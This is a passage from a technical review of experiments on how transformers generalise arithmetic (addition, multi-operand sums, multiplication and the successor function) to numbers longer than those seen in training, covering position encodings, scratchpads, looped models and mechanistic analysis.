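The length to which models generalised grew faster than the length they were trained on. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer numbers. Those trained on up to 20 digits generalised to 25, those trained on up to 30 to 45, and those trained on up to 40 to 100. The models trained on shorter numbers got more examples, up to 120 million for the 10-digit range, so a shortage of data does not explain their weaker results. Larger models did not reliably do better. A model with 5 million parameters trained on up to 40 digits scored 80% at 100 digits, higher than one with 268 million.

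### The spread between runs

The 98% figure comes from the best run, and the others varied widely. In ten runs, Zhou and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the starting weights. All ten had almost no training error after 10,000 steps and were perfect within the trained range, but their accuracy on longer sums differed greatly. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes the range as near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% accuracy at 90. In another 15 runs, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Changing the order alone could also change the outcome, though some starting weights did well in every order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run.

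Evidently many different procedures fit sums of up to 40 digits equally well, and which one a run learns depends on chance. Training error doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones, so a researcher has to test them on long sums and use those results to choose the best of ten. The best run shows that training can find weights that work at 100 digits, but with this recipe it usually didn't.

Stronger regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, reduced the spread only a little.

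The errors look more like occasional slips than the result of a wrong method. In the runs that generalised, more than 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly along the number. At 98% exact match on 100-digit sums, that comes to about one wrong digit in 5,000. Errors were about as common without a carry as with one, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that carries are not a major obstacle. The contrast with Jelassi's encoders makes sense, because reversing the digits makes each carry available from the column just finished. But the test sums were random and contained few long carry chains, so the results provide little evidence about those.

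Models with the other encodings failed more systematically. They did not keep track of where the sum began or ended, and they stopped generating output too early.

### Shared labels for matching digits

Index hints have a cost. They double the length of the text, and the model has to write the hints as well as the digits. Position coupling puts the same information into the position encoding. Cho and colleagues illustrate it with 653 + 49 = 702. They pad the shorter number and the answer with zeros and reverse only the answer, which gives 653+049=2070. Then they label the tokens, here starting from 6:

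| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

All three ones digits have the label 8, all the tens digits 7, and all the hundreds digits 6. To write the answer, a model only has to move down one label at a time:

1. At the equals sign, labelled 9, the next label is 8. The operand digits there are 3 and 9, which make 12, so the model writes 2.
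2. The next label is 7, with the digits 5 and 4. The three digits labelled 8 reveal a carry, so the total is 10, and the model writes 0.
3. At label 6 the digits are 6 and 0. The digits labelled 7 reveal another carry, and the model writes 7.
4. No operand digit has the label 5, and nothing carries over from label 6, so the model writes the final 0.

The starting label is random during training and fixed during testing. Randomizing it trains every label up to a chosen maximum, even though the training sums are short.

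Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models on sums of up to 30 digits. Median accuracy over eight runs stayed above 95% for sums of up to 200 digits, the longest the labels allowed. Training on 10 digits was enough for sums of 70 digits, and training on 20 was enough for 135. This result is much steadier than a best-of-ten figure. However, the team kept the version of the model from each run that had the lowest error on 200-digit validation sums, so long sums influenced the choice of weights even though the model never trained on them.

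In the same experiments, models trained on 30 digits with index hints reached at most 50 digits, close to the 45 that Zhou and colleagues had found. Models with one to five layers did about equally well, and the median for six layers was slightly lower. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper models more easily learn a shortcut that works only within the range of lengths used in training.

McLeish and colleagues independently had nearly the same idea. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits of each operand and of the answer from the lowest digit up, with all the numbers reversed and no padding. They trained each 16-layer model for a day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums of up to 20 digits. On longer sums, with up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with these embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy over three runs. Feeding the original problem back in at every layer and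 reusing a block of layers together raised that to 99.1%.

The models kept working up to about 120 digits, six times the trained length. The limit comes from the random starting label, which is drawn from 1 to 100. The answer to a 20-digit sum can have 21 digits, so the labels go no higher than 120 in training, and the model never trained on any above that. McLeish and colleagues point out that a wider range of starting labels would allow longer sums.

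A random start helps little unless tokens share position numbers. Cho and colleagues also trained models in which each token had its own position number, again with a random start so that all positions got trained, but these models did not generalise well. When each token has its own number, a longer sum brings new positions and also puts matching digits further apart, and a random start solves only the first problem.

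*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) isolates the effect of unfamiliar distances, using a copying task instead of arithmetic. The models copy ten tokens after a delay, always within a text of 256 tokens, so the tests introduce no new positions. Models trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens lost accuracy at other delays. Those without any position encoding did best, and those with rotary encoding did worst. If the same holds for sums, unfamiliar distances alone would be enough to reduce a model's accuracy at addition. Shared labels avoid this problem because matching digits have the same label at every length.

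### Letting the computation grow

All the models so far apply a fixed number of layers to each answer digit. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, instead ran one block of layers over the whole problem again and again, with more passes for longer numbers. Binary addition suits such a loop. Take 1011 + 0110. Add each column without carrying, which gives 1101, and write the carries in a second row, shifted one place to the left, which gives 0100. Then treat the two rows as a new sum and repeat:

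- 1101 and 0100 give 1001 and 1000
- 1001 and 1000 give 0001 and 10000
- 0001 and 10000 give 10001, with no carries left

Each pass does the same simple thing, and n + 1 passes are always enough for n-digit numbers.

Fan and colleagues gave their models only the problem, the answer, and the number of passes, without these intermediate rows. They set the number of passes equal to the number of digits. A 7-digit sum had to be correct after seven passes and an 8-digit sum after eight, so the same block received feedback at many different depths. After training on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, the models were still almost perfect on numbers ten digits longer, where fixed-depth models that write one token at a time failed.

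The numbers were written in the usual digit order, and the models had no position encoding, hints or shared labels, but the researchers had to supply the number of passes during training. They also supplied it in the main tests, although letting the model stop at the pass where it was most confident worked too. For addition, the exact number of passes mattered little because the answer did not change once the model had reached it. Later work, including the 2026 paper on learned stochastic stopping, has used the same task.

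Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, trained tiny looped models on three kinds of bracketed expression, none of which involves multi-digit addition: true-or-false formulas, single-digit arithmetic in which only the last digit of the result counts, and nested operations on lists. In the arithmetic task, for example, ((2 + 3) * 4) equals 20, so the correct answer is 0. The arithmetic model has 924 parameters. After training on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, the models got every test expression right, with up to 30 levels and, in arithmetic, up to 18,085 tokens.

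Ito and colleagues state that the design does not directly support long addition with carrying. In each pass, the model finds the innermost brackets and replaces their contents with the result, and it stops when no brackets remain. The brackets mark which symbols belong together, and the position encoding is built to count them. Most ordinary looped transformers given the same training did not master the arithmetic task even at one and two levels of nesting. The few that did scored between 10% and 23% at three levels, where guessing gives 10%. This is compatible with the results of Fan and colleagues, whose models trained on 19 different lengths rather than two depths.

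### Training on the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues extended the training without changing the transformer. They first trained a 14-million-parameter model, with no position encoding, on 2 million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits, written with their digits reversed. Then they had it answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits and trained it further on those answers, right or wrong, mixed with the earlier data. The next round used 18 digits, and so on. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although it had generated all its training answers for sums of more than 16 digits itself.

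The method relies on a model being nearly always right one digit beyond its current range. Otherwise, its mistakes enter the training data and lead to more mistakes, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. They tested this by planting errors in the training data. The model tolerated them up to a point and then collapsed, and it tolerated more after 20 rounds than after 5. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as a missing digit, did more harm than random numbers.

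The process broke down within ten rounds when the digits were in ordinary order. The model's most common mistake was giving answers that were too short. The correct answer to an n-digit sum has n or n + 1 digits, so a much shorter answer must be wrong. The team therefore discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a model that started from 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

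For multiplication, where the model also wrote out its working, the team trained five models and kept only answers that at least four of them gave. Together with the length filter, this took the models from multiplying two 5-digit numbers to multiplying two 9-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds.

The "16 to 100 digits" result needs qualifying when compared with the others, because by the end the model had trained on sums of nearly every length up to the one in the test. The model extrapolated one digit at a time, and people supplied the longer problems and decided how fast to lengthen them. The result does show that a standard transformer can generalise reliably over one short step and repeat that step dozens of times. The number of extra digits the model could handle also grew from round to round. Lee and colleagues used this to speed up the schedule, but they chose the new lengths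 by checking the model's accuracy against correct answers.

### The results side by side

| Study | Trained length | Tested length | Ratio | Help supplied | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | 1–5 | 15 | 3 | Relative encoding, padding to test length | 98.3%, mean of 3 runs, best model |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1–40 | 100 | 2.5 | FIRE, randomised positions, reversal, index hints | Over 98%, best of 10 runs |
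| Cho and colleagues | 1–30 | 200 | 6.7 | Shared labels, zero-padding, reversed answer | Over 95%, median of 8 runs |
| McLeish and colleagues | 1–20 | Up to 100 | 5 | Shared labels, reversal, reused layers | 99.1%, mean of 3 runs |
| Fan and colleagues | 1–19, binary | About 30 | 1.5 | Number of passes | Almost perfect |
| Lee and colleagues, reversed | 1–16 | 100 | 6.3 | Own answers at each new length | Almost perfect |
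| Lee and colleagues, ordinary order | 1–10 | 70 | 7 | Own answers, length filter | Over 98% |

The ratio is a rough measure, since it is higher for going from 5 digits to 15, which adds 10 columns, than for going from 40 to 100, which adds 60. For Lee and colleagues, the trained length in the table counts only sums that came with correct answers. Among models trained once on a fixed range, those with shared labels got furthest, and did so in typical runs.

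### Who aligns the digits

The main objection to the shared-label results is that the designer has solved the harder part of the task for the network. Zhou and colleagues and McLeish and colleagues both regard finding the matching digits as harder for a transformer than adding them, and shared labels mark which digits match. Fan and colleagues call such encodings tailor-made for particular arithmetic problems. Cho and colleagues openly describe their method as a way to build the known structure of a task into a transformer, and they leave for future work any tasks whose structure nobody has specified.

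The objection goes beyond alignment to claim that the designers turned a long problem into many short ones, so the network only had to learn the short one. With a random starting label and a reversed answer, each step of a 200-digit sum looks almost exactly like a step of a 30-digit sum. The labels are familiar, the digits and the carry come from the same small set of cases, and the five digits that matter sit under two neighbouring labels. Almost the only difference is that the network must ignore about 600 tokens instead of 90.

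The labels group the digits but contain no arithmetic, so the network still has to learn what 5 and 4 make, and that an answer digit smaller than the column sum means a carry. There is some direct evidence that it does. Cho and colleagues examined a small model trained on sums of up to 5 digits while it added 6-digit numbers. One of its two attention heads attended to the current column and the other to the previous column for the carry, much as in the adder the team built by hand for its proof, although nobody had imposed this arrangement on the trained model. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because attention shows where a model reads, not what it computes from the digits. But a model that ignored carries could not get 95% of 200-digit sums right, since nearly half the columns of a random sum receive one.

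A model that depends on shared labels to align digits is like a child who learns to add on squared paper, where the columns are laid out in advance. Few people would deny that the child has learned to add. But if 653 + 49 is written on a single line, the child can usually set out the columns without help, and the model can't.

Partial help with alignment may also not be enough. Zhou and colleagues wrote each pair of matching digits side by side, so that the model no longer had to find the pairs, but length generalisation did not improve. The model now made its mistakes in the neighbouring position of the answer, because it still had to work out which pair came next. Shared labels solve that problem as well, since the next label is always one lower.

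The reply seems right about the carry, since models with shared labels learn a carry rule from short sums and can apply it reliably over 200 columns. But the objection also seems right about place value, because this success is no evidence that a transformer would learn from examples which digits belong together. Experiments without shared labels are more relevant to that question. Fan's looped models found the matching digits in ordinary binary sums with no position encoding, and they handled sums about ten digits longer than those in training. Lee's models also had no labels or position encoding, and they reached 100 digits only by training at each new length along the way.

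## Training experiments with more operands and longer outputs

With shared labels, transformers trained on 30-digit sums could add 200-digit numbers, but only two at a time. Adding more numbers is a different test because each extra number changes the arithmetic in every column.

### Why an extra operand is harder than an extra digit

With two operands, the carry never exceeds 1, and longer numbers bring no new combinations of digits and carry. With ten operands, a column can total 99 and send a carry of 9, and with thirty it can total 299 and send a carry of 29. Totals above 99 are common with thirty operands, since thirty random digits add to 135 on average. If a model has trained on up to ten numbers and must add thirty and output only the answer, almost every column has a total that never occurred in training.

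Carries also become harder to recover as the number of operands grows. With up to ten operands, a model that writes the lowest digit first can work out the carry from the operand digits and answer digit in the column it has just finished. With eleven, those digits may not be enough. Suppose the operand digits in a column add to 50. An incoming carry of 0 gives a total of 50, and an incoming carry of 10 gives 60. The answer digit is 0 in both cases, but the carry into the next column is 5 in the first and 6 in the second.

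The model also has to read more digits at each step. In their paper on sums of many numbers, Cho and colleagues examined a model they had trained to write only the answer. When it added eleven 11-digit numbers, it attended to eleven positions for each digit it wrote.

### Running totals and two sets of labels

Cho and colleagues avoid these problems with a scratchpad that turns one long sum into a series of two-number sums. The model starts from zero, adds the operands one at a time, and writes each running total with its lowest digit first. For 57 + 48 + 96, the whole sequence is 057+048+096=000>750>501>102, where 750 means 57, 501 means 105, and 102 is the answer, 201.

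Labels that mark only the column are not enough here. They would give the 7, the 8 and the 6 the same label, and the model has to pick out one of them. Each token therefore gets a second label that shows which number it belongs to:

| Part of the sequence | Tokens | Column labels | Number label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 0 5 7 + | 4 3 2 1 | 1 |
| Second operand | 0 4 8 + | 4 3 2 1 | 2 |
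| Third operand | 0 9 6 | 4 3 2 | 3 |
| Starting total | = 0 0 0 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 |
| Total after 57 | > 7 5 0 | 1 2 3 4 | 2 |
| Total after 48 | > 5 0 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 3 |
| Total after 96 | > 1 0 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 4 |

To write a new total, the model adds the operand and the earlier total whose number labels are one lower. The total 501 has the label 3, so it comes from the two numbers labelled 2, 048 and 750. In column 2, 8 + 7 = 15, so the model writes 5. In column 3, 4 + 5 plus the carry makes 10, so it writes 0. In column 4, only the carry is left, so it writes 1.

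Cho and colleagues trained a transformer with about 63 million parameters on 500,000 sums of 2 to 10 operands, each with 1 to 10 digits. They tested it on every combination of 2 to 30 operands and 1 to 30 digits, with 1,000 problems for each of the 870 combinations. They counted a response as correct only if both the working and the answer were right. Median accuracy was at least 67.8% in every combination. A smaller network, with two layers of two attention heads each, had a median accuracy over six runs of at least 90.0% in every combination.

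The models needed both the scratchpad and the labels. Without a scratchpad, accuracy was close to zero outside the trained range. With a scratchpad but either no position encoding or the relative encoding FIRE instead of the labels, the models barely managed to add thirteen 12-digit numbers and failed completely on thirteen 13-digit numbers. The pattern was similar for parity, where the scratchpad records whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Without a scratchpad, models fell to chance just beyond the trained lengths. Adding a scratchpad extended them to about 35 bits, and adding both a scratchpad and shared labels extended them to 100.

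Accuracy was about the same with 20,000 training sums as with 10 million. Training on a wider range helped, and so did padding the numbers with zeros, although models without padding still did reasonably well below 25 digits. A one-layer network with two heads handled more operands but failed as soon as the numbers got longer. One layer was enough with four heads, the number used in the hand-built adder for this format.

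### What the working costs

With k operands and every number padded to width w, the model writes k + 1 totals of w digits each, including the initial total of all zeros, and puts k separators between them. The output is therefore (k + 1)w + k tokens long.

| | Largest training size | Largest test size |
|---|---|---|
| Operands, k | 10 | 30 |
| Width, w | 11 | 32 |
| Tokens with working | 131 | 1,022 |
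| Tokens in a bare answer | 11 | 32 |

An end marker brings the last total to the 1,023 tokens that Cho and colleagues give.

Writing out the working makes each step much easier. Each digit of the bare answer to a thirty-number sum combines thirty digits with a carry of up to 29, while each digit of a running total depends on at most five earlier digits, as in any two-number sum written lowest digit first. But the model then has to get about a thousand tokens right in a row. If errors were independent, 90% exact match over 1,022 tokens would allow at most one error in about 9,700 tokens, compared with one in about 300 for a bare 32-digit answer. Working would therefore improve exact match only if it cut the error rate per token by more than a factor of 32. It clearly helped here, since the models without it got almost nothing right at this size.

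Including intermediate steps in the training text can also shorten training. In *Shattered Compositionality*, a small model took about 60,000 training iterations to learn sums such as 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 from answers alone. When the training text also grouped the digits by place value, as in 100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3), the model needed 10,000. When the text gave each group's total as well, the model needed 1,000. Neither format led the model to master the lowest digits first.

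### Multiplication with two growing factors

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one factor by every digit of the other, so Cho and colleagues split the working into two stages. For 37 × 925, the model first multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the 5. It writes the products 185, 74 and 333 with their digits reversed, as 581+470+333. It then adds these products one at a time, shifting each one a place further, and writes the running totals, also reversed, as 58100>52900>52243. The last total is 34,225.

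This format needs three sets of labels. The first matches the digits of 37 with the digits of each partial product, the second matches each digit of 925 with the partial product it produces, and the third marks place value after the shift, so that the 4 in 74 counts as tens.

After training on factors of up to 10 digits each, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 with a median accuracy of at least 78.55% over four runs. With other position encodings and the same format for intermediate steps, the limit was roughly 12 digits by 12. The intermediate steps grow faster in length than the factors. They take up to N(2M + N + 3) − 1 tokens for factors of M and N digits, which is 329 for 10 by 10 digits and 869 for 20 by 15, though the product has at most 35 digits.

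Lee and colleagues trained models without the labels, on the models' own unfiltered working, starting from 5-digit factors. After seven rounds, accuracy on 6-digit factors was only 13.7%, and the models often left out intermediate steps. Five models averaged 31% accuracy on products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, but when at least four of them agreed, the shared answer was right 93.3% of the time, so agreement was a good guide to which answers to keep. With filtering and a faster schedule, the models progressed to multiplying two 10-digit numbers in 19 rounds.

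Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, studied idealised transformers in which each attention head reads only a fixed number of top-scoring positions. They proved that if the number of layers and heads is also fixed, the intermediate working needed to multiply two N-bit numbers must grow at least in proportion to N. With too little working, the chance of correctly writing the product of two random N-bit numbers shrinks exponentially as N grows. They also constructed a one-layer network whose working grows only in proportion to N, so the school method's quadratic growth is not necessary.

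The proof gives little information about how many working tokens a network needs in practice. Baliga and Kim give explicit constants for a network with one layer and one head, where the theorem rules out success with N/4096 or fewer working tokens. For 40,960-bit numbers, that is ten tokens. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary attention, which can mix information from every position.

### Multiplication on a grid

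A common explanation for these difficulties, also given in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), is that digits of a product depend on digits far apart in the text. The paper also describes networks that did learn multiplication, including one trained by gradually removing written steps. In their first layer, these networks attended to the correct pairs of digits.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing numbers in a line. Wei instead puts two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its two bits. Cells on the same diagonal have the same place value. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the diagonals add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the lowest place. Carrying turns these totals into 100011,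 which is 35. Every operation is local, because values move along their diagonal one cell at a time and each carry goes to a neighbouring cell.

A network with 321 parameters learned this update rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network is a cellular automaton, which updates every cell by the same rule, using only values from the cell and its neighbours. When Wei applied it repeatedly, it got every test product right up to 4,096 bits, although the longer tests used only 50 pairs per length. Transformers and other networks given the same grid failed beyond the trained sizes. Wei reports that they all predicted single steps perfectly and made errors only when repeating them. This can't be true of every network, because one of them processed each cell separately and had no information about what was arriving from neighbouring cells.

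The result shows that a good layout can remove the need to look at distant positions. But the bits are multiplied and the results sorted by place value before the network starts, so it only has to shift and carry. During training, the network also received the correct next state of the grid at every step. The highest bit of a product still depends on the lowest bits of the factors. The grid spreads that dependence over thousands of short steps, and the number of cells it needs grows with the square of the length. Wei's argument is strongest as a warning against blaming multiplication itself for failures on one-line text, but it does not show that a network could find the grid.

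### Procedures written out in full

Cho's working gives the running totals but not the carries. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, spelled out more. They modelled their format on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes one symbol on a tape at a time. At each step, the transformer copies what is left of the problem and makes a small change. In this format, the working for 653 + 49 is:

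- 65d+4j(1,2)
- 6f+e(1,02)
- g+^(0,702)

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column in use, and ^ marks a number with no digits left. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far. In the first line, 3 + 9 = 12 gives a carry of 1 and the digit 2.

After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model got 98% of 100-digit sums right. A 100-digit sum in this format needs roughly 15,000 digits of working, so the model made about one error per 750,000 digits if errors were independent. Most of those digits are copies, and Hou and colleagues used a position encoding, Hard-ALiBi, that had worked well for copying long text in earlier research. It restricts some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and gives the others no position information. Accuracy on long sums still varied a lot across five random seeds. The same approach was about 97% accurate at multiplying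 a 100-digit number by a 1-digit or 3-digit number.

Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten random Turing machines. The models predicted a single step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. The team did not test whether the models could run a machine for many steps, over which errors might accumulate.

*Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) never gives the network a long number. For 79 + 14, the network first receives 94 and returns 13, the sum of 9 and 4. It then receives 13C71, made up of the previous result and the next two digits, and returns 9. An ordinary program selects the columns and assembles the answer. With this method, the network got more than 1,000 sums of up to 1,000 digits right, and some with 300,000 digits. But for operands of equal length there are only 2,100 possible inputs, 100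 for the ones column and 20 × 100 for the rest, and the program handles the length. Patriota replies that people don't add long numbers in a single step either. That is a fair defence of the method, but people also keep track of their place in the sum, which the program does here.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, used this division of labour to guarantee correct calculations at any length, under certain conditions. A small pretrained model looks at three cells of a written sheet at a time, and a program moves the view. The model learned 2,446 table entries, 242 of them for addition, which cover everything the program can show it during arithmetic. Before this training it got only 12 right. Mohsenvand proved that if every entry is correct and the program is sound, every calculation is correct, whatever its length. The guarantee depends on the restricted view. When a model can also read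 its earlier steps, as with a scratchpad, no finite set of tests can guarantee correctness at every length. Mohsenvand constructed models that pass every test up to a chosen length and fail on longer runs.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to track their own position in the numbers by issuing commands that move pointers along the digits and read them. The training examples are complete records of long addition with numbers of up to 5 digits. Mamba and the older LSTM, which both compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A transformer trained on the same records failed on numbers longer than those in training. When trained to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits by a 2-digit number, Mamba was perfect with 1,000-digit first factors, while the better of two transformers reached 33% accuracy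 with 20-digit ones.

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained networks to imitate a program that does arithmetic on a grid. The demonstrations include each symbol the program reads and writes and each move it makes, but not the internal state that determines them. For decimal addition, the best network trained on 225 demonstrations with numbers of at most 3 digits. It made no errors in tests of up to 2,450 digits, where one sum takes about 12 million moves, compared with at most 70 in training. For decimal multiplication, it reached 180 digits after training on 10,000 demonstrations with numbers of up to 5 digits. Both sets of tests stopped at these lengths because the computer ran out of memory. Each length was tested on only ten random pairs plus all the pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit.

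### Being taught and finding out

Papazov and colleagues object that Turing Programs make the task trivial, because the transformer only has to memorise an algorithm that the researchers wrote. On this view, success shows that a network can carry out a procedure, but not that it can discover one. How well the objection applies to each experiment depends on what the training set contains.

| Study | In the training data | Left for the network to learn | Supplied when it runs |
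|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, sums | Running totals | Digit sums and carries | Labels for column and number |
| Hou and colleagues | Current digits, carry and answer so far | Digit sums and exact copying | Nothing beyond the position encoding |
| Patriota | Every column total | A table of digit sums | A program that feeds in columns |
| Mohsenvand | Every table entry | The table | A program that moves the view |
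| Malach and colleagues | Every command and written step | Which action comes next | A tool that moves pointers and reads digits |
| Papazov and colleagues | Every symbol and move | The teacher's internal states | A grid to read and write on |
| Wei | The next state of the grid | The local update rule | Partial products in place |

The objection holds for Patriota's network, since every training example is one complete step of column addition, and it applies almost as fully to Turing Programs. It only partly holds for Cho's models. The researchers taught them to add the operands one at a time, but the working shows no carries, so the models had to learn the carry rule from the totals. Papazov's network had the most to learn on its own, but the researchers still gave it a substantial hint by giving it exactly as many internal dimensions as the teacher had states, which is 20 for decimal addition.

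A network doesn't automatically carry out a procedure it has been taught. Malach's transformer was shown every step of long addition but still failed on longer numbers. Cho's models without shared labels were trained on the same intermediate steps as the successful ones but failed to add thirteen 13-digit numbers. Worked examples of 5-digit sums don't show how to continue to a sixth digit, so the network has to learn a rule that keeps working, even though a rule that stops at five digits would fit the training data equally well. Success on problems longer than those in training is therefore evidence that the network has generalised the procedure, even if it did not invent it.

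To show that it had discovered the whole method, a network would have to learn from problems and answers alone. Papazov and colleagues compare their results with the Neural GPU, an older design that did this. After training on about 200,000 examples with binary numbers of up to 20 bits, it could add and multiply random 2,000-bit numbers. However, only a few seeds and settings produced that result, and all the trained models failed on some highly regular problems only a few digits long.

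## Training experiments with the successor function

The successor function, which adds one to a number, is about the smallest task on which a network could discover a carrying procedure from problems and answers alone. The network doesn't have to pair up the digits of two numbers, which was the main obstacle in two-number sums. Most of the number stays the same, and the difficulty is finding where the carry stops.

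### The rule in binary

In binary, adding one has three cases:

- The number 1 becomes 10.
- If the last digit is 0, it becomes 1 and the other digits stay as they are.
- If the last digit is 1, it becomes 0 and the same rule applies to the digits before it.

For example, the successor of 1011 (eleven) is 1100 (twelve). The rule changes the last 1 to 0 and moves on to 101. This also ends in 1, so the rule changes that 1 to 0 and moves on to 10. This ends in 0, so it becomes 11, and adding back the two 0s gives 1100.

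A rule like this uses structural recursion, in which a function calls itself only on a smaller part of its input. Each call removes one digit, so the recursion must end. The recursion depth is the number of times the rule runs, which is 3 for 1011.

Changing the last 0 in the binary number to 1 and every 1 after it to 0 gives the same answer without recursion. If the number has no 0, the answer is a 1 followed by as many 0s as the number has digits. A network could carry out this method in parallel.

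Random data contain few deep recursions. The last k digits of a uniformly random binary number are all 1 with probability 2^(−k), so half of such numbers end in 0 and need no carry, while only about one in a thousand ends in ten or more 1s.

### Models trained on numbers of up to 17 bits

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers on the successor function and tried to work out what the models had learned. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues extends that study.

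They wrote each number as the series of steps that builds it. The symbol 01 stands for the number one, X0 for "put a 0 on the end", and X1 for "put a 1 on the end". They trained separate models on the natural order, with the highest digit first, and on the reversed order, which suits the recursive rule.

| Number | Binary | Natural order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1011 | 01 X0 X1 X1 | X1 X1 X0 01 |
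| 12 | 1100 | 01 X1 X0 X0 | X0 X0 X1 01 |
| 15 | 1111 | 01 X1 X1 X1 | X1 X1 X1 01 |
| 16 | 10000 | 01 X0 X0 X0 X0 | X0 X0 X0 X0 01 |

The names of the symbols don't matter, so the researchers can replace them with arbitrary letters when they test a pretrained model that may already know binary numbers. They also point out that a person who expects a short recursive rule can infer the whole rule from the successors of the numbers one to six.

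The transformers had far more training data. The largest training set contained the numbers from 1 to 131,072, which include every positive number of up to 17 bits, but only 128 of them end in ten or more 1s and 17 consist entirely of 1s, one for each length.

Each model had two encoder layers, which processed the input, and two decoder layers, which produced the answer one token at a time. The team added a random amount of padding before each number so that the models also trained on later positions. Encoder-only and decoder-only models with four layers generalised less well to longer numbers.

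The main models were nearly perfect on the training data. Their test errors clustered near the greatest recursion depth possible at each length, especially in the natural order. Zhang and colleagues also trained some models only on numbers with a recursion depth of at most 3 or at most 6. With this restriction, natural-order models trained with a low learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step) lost accuracy more steeply on longer numbers, although they still fitted their training data almost perfectly. In the reversed order, the restriction did little harm at either learning rate. These test scores are averages over all the depths possible at each length, so deep cases count for much more than they would in a random sample.

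### Reconstructing what the models learned

Zhang and colleagues first examined the attention patterns and found what they call a recursion head in the last decoder layer. In the natural order, this head attended to the last bit before the run of changing digits and stayed there until the end of the answer. In the reversed order, it attended to any X1 the model had already written.

To test what these patterns suggested, the researchers intervened on the models during generation. In the natural order, replacing some of the tokens already generated made little difference, and the model still finished the answer correctly. Changing the position signals had a large effect. When the researchers gave a token the position signal of the bit just before the changing digits, the model produced an X1 followed by X0s, as if it had reached that point. Changing the signal near the end of the answer could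 make the model stop immediately.

From this they reconstructed the natural-order procedure:

1. Work out from the input where copying should end and where the answer should end.
2. Copy the digits up to the first of those places.
3. Write one X1, then X0s until the end.

For 1011, the model copies the leading 1, writes a 1, and fills the rest with 0s, which gives 1100.

In the reversed order, the model writes X0s until it reaches the position of the first X1, writes that X1, and copies everything after it. It uses its own output to determine which stage it is in. When the researchers placed an X1 too early, the model switched to copying and copied the rest perfectly in about 93% of cases.

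The natural-order procedure gives the right answer for every number that contains a 0. It fails when every digit is 1, because then there is no digit before the carry's stopping point to copy up to. The natural-order models got all of these inputs wrong, and in 91% of the failures the answer was one X0 too short. For 1111, that mistake would give 1000 (eight) instead of 10000 (sixteen). The model locates the place just before the carry in the padding, writes 01 there instead of X1, and so finishes one digit early.

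A random test would almost never reveal this flaw, because only one number at each length is all ones. A procedure with the flaw is right on all but one of the 65,536 numbers with exactly 17 bits, and on all but one of the about a trillion numbers with 41 bits.

Zhang and colleagues call the learned procedures shortcuts partly because they are not recursive. That seems too strict, since the non-recursive version of the rule is correct at every length. The network failed because it learned only one of the rule's two cases. The researchers also maintain that nobody could identify the edge cases without first understanding what the model had learned, but a programmer testing the rule would probably try all-ones numbers anyway, because only these carry the recursion all the way down to the number 1. Reconstructing what the model learned is more useful for explaining why the answers are one digit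 short.

The team also looked for signs of recursion in the models' internal vectors. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the average encoder vector whether a number needed a carry, and these were right only 51% to 66% of the time on test data. This is weak evidence against recursion, because whether a carry occurs depends on a single digit, and averaging over the whole number may hide that digit.

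The recursion head appeared gradually as the team raised the learning rate, and models trained at a low rate followed the reconstructed procedure less reliably on longer numbers.

### Repairing the missing case

If the models fail on all-ones inputs because these are rare, training on more of them should help. Zhang and colleagues duplicated the edge cases in the training set and tested the models on numbers of 18 to 41 bits. Accuracy on the edge cases rose considerably in both orders, and accuracy on other numbers changed little. Giving the edge cases more weight in each update, instead of duplicating them, made the models worse on ordinary numbers.

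So the architecture could handle the missing case, but the usual training data was inadequate for learning it. Index-hinted addition in the ordinary digit order had a similar problem, which Zhou, Bradley and colleagues fixed by training on an even spread of carry lengths.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to carry out one step of the recursion at a time. They used a marker, S, for "add one to what follows". In the reversed order, five (101 in binary) goes through these stages on its way to six (110):

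- S X1 X0 01
- X0 S X0 01
- X0 X1 01

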